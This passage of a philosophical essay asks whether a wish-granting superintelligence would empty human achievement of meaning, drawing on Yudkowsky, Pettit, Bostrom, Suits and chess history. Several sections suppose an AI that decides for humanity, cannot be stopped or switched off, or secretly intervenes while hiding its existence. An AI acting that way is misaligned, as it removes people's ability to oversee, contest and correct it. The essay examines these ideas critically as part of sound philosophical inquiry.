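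He also considered having a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome before the AI acted and answer only yes or no. But he asked whether people from the past should have a veto over the future. Some Americans from 1800, if they could have seen the year 2000, would have objected to the end of slavery, and even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A judge from our time might reject an equally good future.

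This is a strong argument for looking beyond what people want now. However, Americans changed their minds about slavery by arguing, fighting a war and living with the results. The AI would have skipped that process and given them the right law, one that they hadn't worked out for themselves. For anyone enslaved in 1800, that would have been better than waiting.

Yudkowsky claims that under his proposal humanity never hands its destiny to "an external god", because the AI acts on humanity's own volition. In a mailing list message, he added that the AI would not be trying to satisfy a volition outside itself, since the same volition would make the decisions about the AI's code. We could compare the AI to the executor of a will. An executor decides very little when following the will a woman wrote, but a great deal when following the will she would have written if she had known more law and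 felt more kindly towards her sister, even if the executor gets it right.

### A power that could stop helping

Even if the AI avoids all this by asking people about every detail that matters and following their actual wishes, they may still depend on its goodwill. In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit defends an old Roman idea of freedom that explains what is wrong with such dependence. On this view, people are dominated when they are subject to a power that could interfere with them at its own discretion, whether or not it does.

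Pettit's standard example is a slave whose kind master never beats her and lets her do what she likes. If freedom were only the absence of interference, she would be free. Pettit thinks she is not, because she can do what she likes only as long as her master allows it. Slaves in this position often have to watch their master's moods and flatter him, but Pettit's objection would apply even if she never had to.

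Someone can have power over a person without dominating him if the person controls how that power is used. Ulysses ordered his sailors to tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. When he pleaded to be untied, the sailors ignored him, as he had instructed.

A wish-granting AI could have power over people either by stopping its help or by actively interfering. If the child needs a new dose of medicine every month and only the AI can make it, the parent depends on the AI continuing to help, and a threat to withhold the medicine would be as effective as a threat of violence. A neighbour who might stop lending his ladder doesn't dominate anyone, because people can buy their own. The mathematician doesn't need the AI's help to work on her theorem, but the AI could prevent her from working.

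Perhaps the AI is so reliably good that it will never do either of these things. Matthew Kramer, a critic of Pettit, imagines a gentle giant who is strong enough to rule everyone in his community but doesn't want to, and goes to live in a cave instead. Kramer thinks the giant hardly reduces anyone's freedom, because he is so unlikely to interfere. An AI whose values never changed would be even safer, since the giant might change his mind.

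If the AI's values were stable, most of what makes life with a master unpleasant would disappear. Nobody would have to fear its moods, and flattery would be useless on a machine that understood people so well. But if it came to believe that mathematics was bad for people, it would act on that belief, and nobody could overrule it. So Pettit's comparison still fits, although people would mainly lose their standing as equals. That loss can matter a great deal, since a freed slave might refuse to go back even if he lived less comfortably than before.

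The comparison with a slave's master fits less well if the AI cannot stop helping. It would then have no choice about whether to help, and people would depend on it as they depend on the sun. Pettit uses the word "domination" only for the power of agents, so depending on the sun is not domination. But if a company can reprogram the AI, the company is in the master's position instead. If nobody can change the AI, nobody can make it leave them alone, and a person who wanted less help might be worse off than a slave who could at least ask her master to stop.

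The AI would resemble Ulysses' sailors only if people could stop it. Usually obeying them is not enough. If the AI stops when asked only because it agrees that stopping is best, it is still the one making the decision.

### Who writes humanity's future

Even if every person had a perfectly obedient AI, their wishes would conflict. Two towns might both wish for the water of the same river. Yudkowsky considered an AI that would simply follow each individual's own volition, but he rejected it as a starting point because its programmers would have to decide in advance how people's wishes interact, and nobody could correct them later. Somebody has to make decisions for everyone, and some critics think that it should be human beings, even if an AI would decide better. (Their worry is different from gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as AI replaces them, without anyone intending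 it.)

Yudkowsky defends a version of this view in *Amputation of Destiny*, an essay about the Culture, the society in a series of science fiction novels by Iain M. Banks. Its people are healthy and beautiful and live for about four hundred years. Superintelligent machines called Minds run their ships and cities, and anyone who wants something asks a Mind how to get it. Yudkowsky thinks the Minds are the Culture's main problem. He compares its people to the children in C. S. Lewis's *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*. The children are supposed to be the heroes, but the lion Aslan musters the army and defeats the witch while they just tag along.

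He does not object to minds greater than ours, but he would like people to grow into them gradually and then decide for themselves who else should exist. Until then, he would prefer a superintelligence that has no experiences and does not compete with people for the leading role. He asks readers whether, if they could have long lives, good health and room to grow either way, they would want new superintelligences alongside them or would rather humans remained the main characters.

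Banks writes that the Culture justified its comfortable life by its good works in other societies. Yudkowsky answers that rescuing people cannot give life a lasting meaning, because eventually no one will need rescuing. Until then, the Minds could do the rescuing better and faster, so they would give a human a small part only to make him feel useful. This argument works better against invented tasks than against the Minds themselves. If a life is good enough to need no justification, as Yudkowsky thinks it should be, it is not obvious why a Mind's presence would spoil it. Some of his readers were not persuaded, and one asked to live in the Culture.

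It is also odd to say that billions of people will stop being main characters, because most people have almost no influence on the course of history now. An AI that took control of it would take very little from each of them. The critic has to say that people care about what "we" do even when they have no part in it themselves. People often do care in this way, and many are glad that humans wiped out smallpox, though they never vaccinated anyone.

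The history of Japan's constitution suggests that nations can also care about who decides. American occupation officials drafted it in about a week in February 1946. The Japanese parliament debated, amended and passed it, and for decades afterwards nobody changed a word. Many Japanese people value it highly, but others still want to replace it, partly because foreigners wrote it. Both sides could agree that it has worked well and still disagree about whether its origin matters. The case also suggests that people can make something their own by keeping it when they could have changed it. They could not do this with an AI's decisions if those decisions were final.

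### A voice from heaven

Samuel finds a much older version of the argument in the Talmud, the central text of Jewish law. Rabbi Eliezer disagrees with the other sages about a legal question. To prove that God is on his side, he makes a tree uproot itself and a stream run backwards. A voice from heaven then announces that Eliezer is right. Rabbi Yoshua replies that the Torah is not in heaven, and the majority overrules Eliezer anyway. Years later, the prophet Elijah says that God smiled at this and said that his children had triumphed over him.

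An opinion piece in The Jerusalem Post tells the same story to explain why people should keep deliberating even if AI makes better decisions. It contrasts AI with the oracle at Delphi, whose answers were so ambiguous that people had to interpret them. A clear and accurate answer leaves people less to do and tempts them to submit to it.

Samuel told the story to Yudkowsky and to the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Bengio sided with the sages. He said human values come from emotion and compassion as well as reason, so even a godlike intelligence could not decide for us what we want. When Samuel asked whether coherent extrapolated volition would change his mind, Bengio said he was not willing to give up that sovereignty. Yudkowsky still wanted the superintelligence, and said he would be broadly comfortable letting it decide whether to drop a bomb if 80 per cent of humanity would be 80 per cent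 coherent about what they would want if they knew everything it knew.

Samuel objects that this could become a tyranny of the majority. Democracies protect minorities with constitutional rights, and people who dislike one government can sometimes move to another country. If one AI made decisions for the whole world forever, they would have nowhere to go. Yudkowsky considered the same danger in 2004. He thought even a majority's volition might choose to forbid the majority from interfering with individuals, but he did not think it was his place to decide this for them.

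The story about the sages only partly supports Bengio. They overrule the voice on a matter of law, where it matters who has the authority to decide as well as what the right answer is. If the voice had told them which plant would cure a dying child, they probably wouldn't have voted on it. They also win because God lets them. He had just moved a tree and a stream for Eliezer, and presumably he could have imposed his ruling on the others. By Pettit's standard, the sages have a benevolent master who respects their decisions.

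We cannot tell from polls how many people agree with Bengio. In a Future of Life Institute poll that Samuel cites, 64 per cent of Americans thought that superintelligence should not be built until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be built. They might fear an accident, object to even a perfect AI being in charge, or both.

### Dependence that people already accept

A defender of the AI can point out that everyone already depends on powers they did not choose, such as their parents, their state and the weather.

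Parents decide what their children eat, where they live and which of their wishes to grant, and most children are better off for it. But good parents also prepare their children to manage without them. Choosing well would not excuse a mother who still chose her son's job and friends when he was forty. A superintelligence might always know better than the people it looked after, so they might never outgrow its care. Yudkowsky suggested that people could gradually become greater minds themselves, which is one way to keep the comparison with parents. He also expected the AI to let people vote directly on their future once their decisions matched what they would want on reflection, although the AI would presumably judge when that was.

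States can imprison people, tax them and send them to war, but Pettit thinks a state can avoid dominating its citizens if they share control of its power, for example through elections, courts and the right to protest. The comparison with states supports giving an AI such power only if people can contest and change its decisions. Thomas Simpson has objected that Pettit's standard is impossible to meet, because a large enough group of citizens could always combine to overpower the rest. If he is right, domination comes in degrees and everyone lives with some of it. But a superintelligence could act alone, while citizens would have to persuade millions of others to join them.

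Nature has killed far more people than any master, but nobody decides who is harmed by a flood. People who lose their homes in one may feel unlucky, but nobody has wronged them. A wish-granting AI that could prevent every flood would change this even if it did nothing, because the victims of the next flood could ask why the AI had allowed it. Depending on nature would then no longer mean depending on no one, since every natural disaster would happen with the AI's permission.

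### Grace and soul-making

Religious people thought about depending on a benevolent power long before anyone thought about AI, and many of them value what they have not earned. Christians call God's unearned favour "grace". The letter to the Ephesians says that salvation is a gift, not the result of people's own works, so that nobody can boast. Having nothing to be proud of is part of the purpose here, whereas in the hollow-core critique it is a loss. In one of Jesus's parables, a landowner pays the men who worked for an hour as much as those who worked all day, and only those who worked all day complain.

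Grace shows that people can find deep meaning in something they did not bring about, but not that they would find it in an AI's gifts. Believers value grace partly because it comes from God, who loves them and has the right to forgive them. An AI might cure someone without loving them, and even a loving AI could not forgive them on God's behalf. Christians also disagree about whether people have to cooperate with grace, and few conclude that a person who has received it should then do nothing.

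Some Jewish thinkers come closer to the critic's view. Mystics called a gift "bread of shame" if it embarrasses its recipient because he has done nothing to deserve it, and they used this idea to explain why God lets people earn their reward. The Nation's *The Jewish Case Against AI* describes a meeting in January 2026 at which strictly Orthodox rabbis in Lakewood, New Jersey, planned a communal fast in protest against AI. They argued that interpreting the Torah is a communal activity that requires toil, and that machines cannot perform religious duties for people. Other strictly Orthodox groups mocked the attempted ban and said that AI has kosher uses. The rabbis' argument is about study, which God commands people to do themselves, so it would not apply to medicine for a sick child.

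The philosopher of religion John Hick gave a reason why a benevolent power might hold back. His book *Evil and the God of Love* (1966) tries to explain why a good God would allow suffering. Hick thought God made people unfinished and placed them in a difficult world so that they could become better through their own choices. He believed goodness gained this way is worth more than goodness God could have given them ready-made. He asks us to imagine a world where nobody could come to harm. A thief's victim would lose nothing, and a falling climber would float to the ground. Nobody there could be brave, or generous to someone in need.

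A world with a wish-granting AI might be rather like this, so Hick's argument would give the AI a reason to leave people some difficulties. Samuel draws a similar lesson from Hick's idea of "epistemic distance", which she explains as God staying out of human affairs to some extent so that people can develop agency and character. Hick mainly used the phrase to mean that God's existence is not obvious, which leaves people free to believe in him or not. An AI could hide its existence and still interfere constantly. Yudkowsky suggested something like this to Samuel when he said that a superintelligence might do best to be a "silent divine intervention", so that nobody would have to choose whether to obey it. People might then develop courage in a world that seemed dangerous, but the AI would still be making the decisions, and people would not know there was anyone to object to.

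Hick's argument is also much harder to accept when there is a particular child to save. Critics have long objected that many people suffer far more than they would need to in order to develop good character, and that suffering crushes some of them. Hick answered partly by appealing to a life after death, in which God would finish the work of making people good. An AI that let a child die so that others could learn compassion could not offer the child that future. The AI could cure the child and still leave a theorem unproved, which would be easier to justify because a mathematician could grow by working on it and few people would suffer in the meantime.

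## Whether self-imposed limits can restore what is lost

The mathematician can decide not to ask for the theorem, so the AI doesn't have to withhold it for her own good. People already turn down easier ways of doing things when they run marathons or knit jumpers. If granted wishes make life too easy, perhaps people can make it harder again whenever they like. The philosopher Bernard Suits analysed this kind of choice in *The Grasshopper: Games, Life and Utopia* (1978), a dialogue in which Aesop's grasshopper defends a life of play while he starves.

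### Unnecessary obstacles

Suits defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A player pursues a goal that can be described without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole. The rules forbid easier ways of reaching it, such as carrying the ball to the hole by hand, and she accepts the rules because they make the game possible. In Hurka and Tasioulas's *Games and the Good* (2006), a pair of essays on why games are worth playing, Hurka shows why her reason for accepting the rules matters. A farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine isn't playing, since he would gladly use the machine if he had one.

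Suppose the mathematician works on her theorem while a wish-granting AI could prove it for her. Her goal is to have a correct proof on paper. She allows herself a pencil, a library and conversations with colleagues, but forbids herself to ask the AI. She accepts this rule because she wants to find the proof herself. By Suits's definition, she is playing a game. If the AI had never existed, she might have written the same lines without playing a game, because she would have had no easier method to give up.

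The mathematician could object that the AI's method isn't an easier way to get what she wants, since she wants to prove the theorem herself. But the same is true of golf, where a player who drops the ball into the hole by hand has not made par. Suits therefore distinguishes success within the game from the bare goal, which is all a cheat can reach. She may still dislike the word "game", but Suits's definition allows games that people care about more than anything else.

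In Suits's Utopia, computers that people control by telepathy supply everything anyone needs. Yorke (2018), in *Bernard Suits on Capacities*, compares them to an endless supply of magic lamps, each granting endless wishes. One Utopian, John Striver, misses having work to do, so he builds houses by carpentry, although he could get one just by asking. Another, William Seeker, does scientific research although the computers already have the answers. Both are playing games, and Suits argues that only games would be left to do in Utopia. He concludes that playing them is the ideal of human existence.

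The Grasshopper is not entirely happy with this conclusion. At the end of the book he has a vision in which the Strivers and Seekers decide that life is hardly worth living if it is only a game. They persuade themselves that houses built by people are better than houses made by computers, and that long-solved scientific problems need solving again. They come to see the computers as enemies and ban them. Eventually everyone forgets that carpentry and science were ever games, and anyone who learned the truth would feel that his life had been for nothing. Research Outreach's *Envisioning Utopia* (2020) describes the reader's choice as one between delusion and oblivion.

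This story is uncomfortable for anyone who thinks that granted wishes are hollow, because the Utopians persuade themselves of nearly the same thing. They cannot bear to live without being needed, so they decide that what people make must be better. The story is also uncomfortable for Suits, because if people would despair on learning that they had only been playing, games may not be enough for them. It doesn't settle whether their despair would be justified.

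### What games have and what they lack

Hurka thinks playing games is good in itself, though not the supreme good. His main reason is that good games are difficult, and like Bradford, he holds that difficulty is part of what makes achievement valuable. He measures difficulty partly by how many smaller goals a person has to reach on the way to a larger one.

Suppose the theorem depends on two lemmas, and each lemma depends on two calculations. In Hurka's simple model, each goal she achieves is worth one unit, plus one more for every other goal she achieved as a means to it. The four calculations are worth one unit each, the two lemmas three each, and the theorem seven, for a total of 17. Seven unrelated calculations would be worth only seven. If she could prove the theorem in a single easy step, it might be worth only one. Hurka calls the model artificial, but it shows how the value of reaching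 a goal can depend on how she reaches it and not on what the goal is good for.

He also finds value in the player's attitude. If difficulty is good, so is loving an activity because it is difficult, just as it is good to be pleased by a friend's happiness. A golfer who plays only for the prize money lacks this second good. The mathematician would have it if she turned down the AI's proof because she loved hard problems, but perhaps not if she turned it down to impress her colleagues.

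Hurka also thinks that a difficult activity is better in itself when it produces something good, and a game cannot give the mathematician this extra value. On this view, we should admire the chess champion Garry Kasparov less than Nelson Mandela, even if winning at chess were as hard as freeing a country. Utopians could play at farming or medicine by doing everything that farmers and doctors do today. But if anyone could get food or a cure by pushing a button, the players would not be feeding or curing anyone who would otherwise have gone without. Similarly, if the mathematician's colleagues have already read the AI's proof, refusing to look at it makes proving the theorem difficult for her again, but it can't make her proof useful to them.

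Hurka does not conclude that we should prefer a world with hunger and disease. A world can lack one good and still be better than any world that has it. Moore pointed out, for example, that the best possible world could not contain compassion for real pain, because nobody in it would be in pain. Few people would want to add pain to that world to make such compassion possible.

Tasioulas replies to Hurka that the main value of games is play itself, not achievement. C. Thi Nguyen emphasises the aesthetic experiences of struggling in a game. Hurka (2022) agrees that these have worth but doubts that they explain as much as Nguyen claims. If Tasioulas or Nguyen is right, self-imposed limits could restore a good deal even when they lead to no impressive feat. In an essay for a general audience, Hurka (2019) also lists pleasure, understanding and love as goods besides achievement.

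Games may also do more than imitate work that was once necessary. Suits thought they could bring out abilities that ordinary life rarely or never calls for, and that we have a duty to start designing such games now. Yorke compares these abilities to pedalling, which people had little chance to do before someone invented the pedal, and imagines a sport that players would control by flexing their back muscles. However, Yorke (2019) argues in *Bernard Suits’ Utopia of Gameplay* that we cannot know whether playing games would be the best possible life in a culture where nobody needs to do anything, because we cannot picture such a culture well enough.

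### Bostrom's five defences

Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, calls such a culture "post-instrumental". Hammerton (2024), in a review also called *Deep Utopia*, distinguishes this from a world without jobs. Bostrom calls the loss of paid work "shallow redundancy", and thinks people could cope by learning to enjoy hobbies, art, nature and conversation. "Deep redundancy" would affect hobbies too. Nobody would need to exercise if tiny robots could condition their muscles overnight, or to study if an AI could edit new knowledge into their brains. Udell, in *David Udell's Shortform*, says that studying in order to learn would then be just masochism.

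In the Clearer Thinking interview *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom compares the things people have to do, from paying the rent to brushing their teeth, to an insect's exoskeleton, because they hold a life together from outside. He wonders what would give life shape without them. Cuthbertson reports in *AI and the meaning of life* that Bostrom's answer has "five rings of defence".

Bostrom's first defence is pleasure, which he calls intellectually uninteresting but thinks might be the most important single good. He thinks people who sneer at it might change their minds if they tried what advanced technology could offer. This defence won't satisfy people who want their happiness to be about something, so he adds four more.

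Bostrom next adds "experience texture", which means that people take pleasure in something worth attending to, such as beauty or truth. Their lives would already be very different from that of a drug user on a dirty mattress. In his review of *Deep Utopia*, the blogger Scott Alexander considers whether someone who lived for a billion years would run out of art. Bostrom is not sure, but thinks people could slightly change what they find interesting whenever that happened. He also observes that a cup of tea on a person's two-hundredth birthday may be as good as one she drank a century earlier.

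The third defence is "autotelic activity", which people do for its own sake. If a woman goes for a walk because she likes walking, an AI that carried her to the end of the path would not have helped her. Such activities needn't have obstacles, as games do, so they would suit people who have no wish to struggle.

Artificial purpose, the fourth defence, does involve struggle. People can adopt a goal for the sake of pursuing it, as golfers and mountaineers do. Bostrom stresses that the goal has to include limits on how to reach it. An AI can put a golfer's ball in the hole, but if her goal is to get it there with her own swings of a club, the AI can't do that for her, for the same reason that it can't grant the mathematician's wish by writing the proof. It could give her lessons, but only if her goal allows them.

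Someone might reply that a purpose people make up for themselves is not a real one, since nothing bad happens if they drop it. Bostrom's last defence, "sociocultural entanglement", is meant for people who feel this way and relies on purposes that come from others.

Hammerton points out that Bostrom doesn't show how to weigh these goods against the meaning people might lose. On Metz's theory, as Bostrom acknowledges, a meaningful life involves producing something of value, which people in a post-instrumental world could no longer do. Bostrom asks why loving and appreciating what is good should not be enough. It may be enough for some people, but not for a doctor who misses having patients.

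### A scarf made by hand

Suppose a man's friend wants a scarf that he has knitted himself. He cares about her and wants her to have it, so he now has a reason to knit. An AI could make an identical scarf in a second, but he would not have knitted it. If the AI passed its own scarf off as his, or talked her out of wanting one, it would not have granted her wish. The AI can teach him to knit and find him good wool, but he has to knit the scarf himself.

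Someone who makes a scarf by hand because his friend doesn't want a machine-made one can't drop his purpose without letting somebody down, whereas a golfer can. He also isn't playing a game by Suits's definition, because he avoids the machine-made scarf for his friend's sake rather than to make his own task possible.

Bostrom admits that an example with only two people sounds artificial, but he thinks subtler versions are common. A tradition may continue only if people take part in it themselves, rather than having robots perform the rituals. The interviewer, Spencer Greenberg, adds that a couple might be disappointed to learn that an AI had written their friend's wedding speech, even if it was very good. Alexander mentions people who fast on Yom Kippur, and a grandmother who wanted her descendants to remember her. The shy man's neighbour may also want him to find his own words when he asks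 her to dinner.

Alexander still finds some of Bostrom's solutions gimmicky. For example, one person could promise to be sad unless another climbs Everest, in order to give the climber the purpose of saving her from sadness. This seems no better than two people each holding a door open so that the other can be polite. If nobody wants the climb for any other reason, the arrangement occupies them both without giving them a reason for what they do.

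The scarf is less vulnerable to this objection because the friend has her own reason for wanting it. The scarf shows that someone spent his evenings thinking of her. This reason might even be stronger in a world of granted wishes, since he could have spent those evenings doing anything he liked.

But purposes like this depend on people continuing to want things from one another. Greenberg has a friend who would still rather discuss her problems with him than with an AI, although she no longer feels that way about all her friends. If AI companions became better company than people, a lonely man might find that nobody wanted a scarf from him. Bostrom doesn't rule this out, and is unsure whether our dislike of the idea is just a prejudice of our generation.

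The purposes are also small compared with curing a disease. Alexander doubts that Utopia could offer many people the chance to make a unique difference to large numbers of others, though he adds that most people don't have that chance now. Bostrom would reply that urgent needs hide quieter values, such as honouring one's ancestors, as the sun hides the stars. If he is right, a scarf might seem more important once there are no more diseases to cure, but we can't easily check this while diseases remain.

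### Chess after the machines

Chess offers some evidence about artificial purposes, because its players have lived with superior machines for decades. IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov, then the world champion, in 1997, and a free phone program can now beat anyone. But people kept playing, and Chess.com grew from 100 million members in December 2022 to more than 200 million by 2025. Many of those accounts are idle, and the pandemic and the television series *The Queen's Gambit* drove much of the growth. Still, the figures are evidence against the idea that people lose interest in an activity once a machine does it better.

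Most chess players respect the limit of playing without a computer's help. Someone playing online could ask a program for the best move within seconds, but would then only be passing on the program's moves. Trust is not always enough when money or reputation is at stake, so chess websites close the accounts of people they catch cheating, and organisers of major tournaments search players for hidden devices.

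Alexander doubts that sports could survive much greater knowledge. He imagines a computer that could work out from a weightlifter's genes and training exactly how much he could lift a year later. The contest would then be between a few people with nearly perfect genes, and one of them might lose because he missed a training session to go to his mother's funeral. Top-level chess has a mild form of this problem, since players memorise long openings prepared with computers. Some now prefer a version that shuffles the pieces on the back row into one of 960 starting positions, which makes memory less important.

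People can therefore rescue a game that has become too predictable, at least for a while. But chess doesn't settle Alexander's further worry about players who could redesign their own bodies and minds, because human chess players all still have human brains. Among redesigned players, the winner might simply be whoever had the best upgrade, and nobody would know how to define an unfair advantage.

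Chess is weaker evidence about activities that used to be useful. Other people never depended on the outcome of a game, so they lost nothing they relied on when machines became better at it. Horses may be a closer comparison. After cars replaced them, people still rode for pleasure, but doctors no longer needed to ride to reach their patients. The mathematician might enjoy her work as a hobby and still miss the time when other people were waiting for her results.

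Chess players are also still needed for other things, so a nurse who plays in the evening doesn't depend on chess for her sense of purpose. People who have built their lives around a game may react differently. Although many people still played Go, Lee Sedol retired from the professional game in 2019, three years after losing to AlphaGo, and said that even if he became the best player, there was something he could not defeat.

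The economist Robin Hanson raises a more general doubt about using people like us as a guide. He thinks people in such a distant future would have values very different from Bostrom's, which he considers typical of left-leaning academics in rich Western countries. He notes that Bostrom says little about honour, conquest or having countless descendants, which people in the past cared about deeply. He also finds it unlikely that people like us would stay rich, peaceful and in control for long among far more capable beings. A wish-granting AI keeps them safe by stipulation, but that does not answer his point about values. Children who grew up with such an AI might find a life of games perfectly serious, or find all of Bostrom's defences as strange as we find duelling.

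### Knowing that one could ask

The mathematician has been stuck for two years and knows the AI would give her the answer if she asked. A critic may say her struggle has become a pretence, since she could end it at any moment.

Someone trying to prove a theorem without the AI's help still has something to lose, because if she asks for the proof, she will never find it for herself. Asking would mean giving up on her goal. In 1978 Reinhold Messner and Peter Habeler became the first people to climb Everest without bottled oxygen. They could have used it, as everyone who reached the summit before them had, but people don't think less of their climb because oxygen was available.

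She can't make the existence of a proof depend on her. Before the AI existed, she could get through a bad month by telling herself that if she gave up, the problem might stay unsolved for a century. Now she can only tell herself that she wants to be the one to solve it. For some people this will be enough. Others may lose their enthusiasm for the work, and they would not be misunderstanding their situation.

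Danger is harder to preserve than difficulty. If the AI can teleport a climber to safety when she falls into a crevasse, she no longer risks her life. Many climbers would welcome this. But for a climber who thinks a mountain only counts if it could kill her, the possibility of rescue spoils the climb even if she never uses it.

### Binding oneself

Alexander's favorite part of *Deep Utopia* is its brief mention of zones where the AI's help would be unavailable, but he sees a problem with them. The climber might enter such a zone, fall into a crevasse and, as she lies dying, shout that she regrets her choice. If somebody rescues her, the danger was never real, but otherwise she dies begging for help that could have come in an instant. Alexander wonders whether people should have a safe word, and whether the law should allow zones without one.

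The AI has less reason to keep its promise to the climber than Ulysses' sailors had to keep theirs when he begged them to untie him. Ulysses expected to come to his senses once the ship had passed the Sirens, and then he could be glad that they had ignored him. If the AI ignores the climber, she will die without ever being glad that it did. Her plea may also be more reasonable than her original wish, since she now knows what dying in a crevasse is like.

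The mathematician would give up much less by binding herself. She could ask the AI to refuse her the proof for ten years, or to give it to her only if she asked again a month later. This would protect her from a weak moment and still let her change her mind. A month's delay would be useless to the climber. Commitments therefore seem to work best where the loss is mild and worst where people want their lives to be at stake.

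Even an unbreakable promise would not make the mathematician's work necessary. Alexander imagines a counterpart to the Amish, who would leave Utopia to do heavy farm work and go hungry if the corn failed. Their hunger would be real, and they would need one another's work to eat, so the farm restores more than the mathematician's promise does. But the community as a whole would go hungry only because it had chosen to live this way.

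This choice is much harder to defend when it affects children. An adult can give up the AI's medicine for herself, but a sick child on the farm has not agreed to go without it. Many real Amish families take their children to hospital, and the farmers could likewise let the AI cure a child with leukaemia while still growing their own food and building their own barns.

Someone could also have the AI make her forget that it exists. Alexander imagines a person who gets bored with bliss and spends a lifetime as Napoleon, with little or no memory of who he was. The mathematician could likewise live in a simulated 1950, believing that the whole profession was waiting for her proof. She would feel all the pressure she had lost, and she would really be doing mathematics. But nobody would be waiting for the proof, and she would have chosen the delusion that the Grasshopper feared for everyone.

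### Better rules and no helper

At the end of *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky proposes that a superintelligence could give people a world that runs on improved rules and then leave them alone in it. The rules would be stable, and simple enough for people to understand and use for their own ends. He observes that people don't pray to gravity to spare their aeroplanes, because they know it doesn't adapt to anyone's needs. They learn how it works and build better aeroplanes. He offers such a world as a minimum that any other way of helping people should at least match.

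In a world where broken bones healed overnight and crops never failed, people would be much better off than we are, but what they did with their healthy bodies and full barns would be up to them. The help would be like the flat gift of a million dollars, which doesn't shrink when the recipient earns more. It would also remove the temptation to ask, because there would be nobody to ask. The mathematician would need neither willpower nor a promise from the AI, and if she proved her theorem, other people could use it.

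One commenter on the essay doubts that the rules could be simple. We might want a rule that no child dies of an illness, but no natural line separates illness from everything else that happens in a body. Applying the rule might therefore take an intelligence, and people would again be living under an alien mind, though a friendly one. Yudkowsky answers that what matters is whether people can predict the rules. We can often predict a judge's decisions, even though her reasoning is very complicated, because we reason in similar ways. He concedes that a world with meddling gods smarter than humans would be less predictable.

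Another commenter suspects that the AI would still determine what people did. Before choosing the rules, it might foresee how everyone's life would go under each possible set, then pick the set that led to the lives it wanted. It would then have settled the outcome as surely as the AI that gave someone exactly $250. To avoid this, it would have to choose rules for their general effects, without foreseeing who would prove which theorem.

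The sick child is the hardest case for this proposal. If the rules don't prevent every fatal illness, some parent will watch a child die of something that the absent AI could have cured. If the rules make a certain herb cure any illness, the child's recovery depends on the parent, but a parent who finds the herb too late will lose the child. Parents would rather have a guarantee, so the best rules would probably protect children completely and leave theorems for people to prove.

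### Who looks after the fence

A zone without the AI needs someone to keep it out and stop visitors from smuggling it in, and the obvious candidate is the AI itself. A critic can say that people in such a zone would be like lions in a game reserve. The lions really hunt, and they go hungry if they fail, but wardens decide where the fence runs and how many antelope there are.

This need not make what people do there any less their own. Hammerton mentions that an AI could design challenges for people. If it chose a problem for the mathematician and then left her to it, it would be like a supervisor who suggests a thesis topic, and nobody thinks a student's proof is fake for that reason. But if the AI secretly dropped a hint whenever she was about to give up, she would be like a boy whose father lets him win at chess. So the AI can design the challenge, provided that it doesn't change it once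 someone has started.

The objection is stronger as a complaint about who is in charge. Unlike lions, who can't ask for a bigger reserve, people could decide where the AI may go and change their minds later. Alexander suggests that politics might survive as a source of purpose in Utopia, because people would still have to settle questions like whether to allow zones without a safe word. If they set the limits together and could change them, the limits would be partly their own.

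People who set limits on the AI would still be relying on it to respect them. The mathematician can promise not to ask for the proof, but she can't stop the AI from telling her, and a town that votes to keep the AI out can't enforce its vote. Even if the AI always kept away, these people would be in the position of Pettit's slave with the kind master. They would have more say if they could switch the AI off, but then the parents of the next sick child would depend on whoever controlled the switch.
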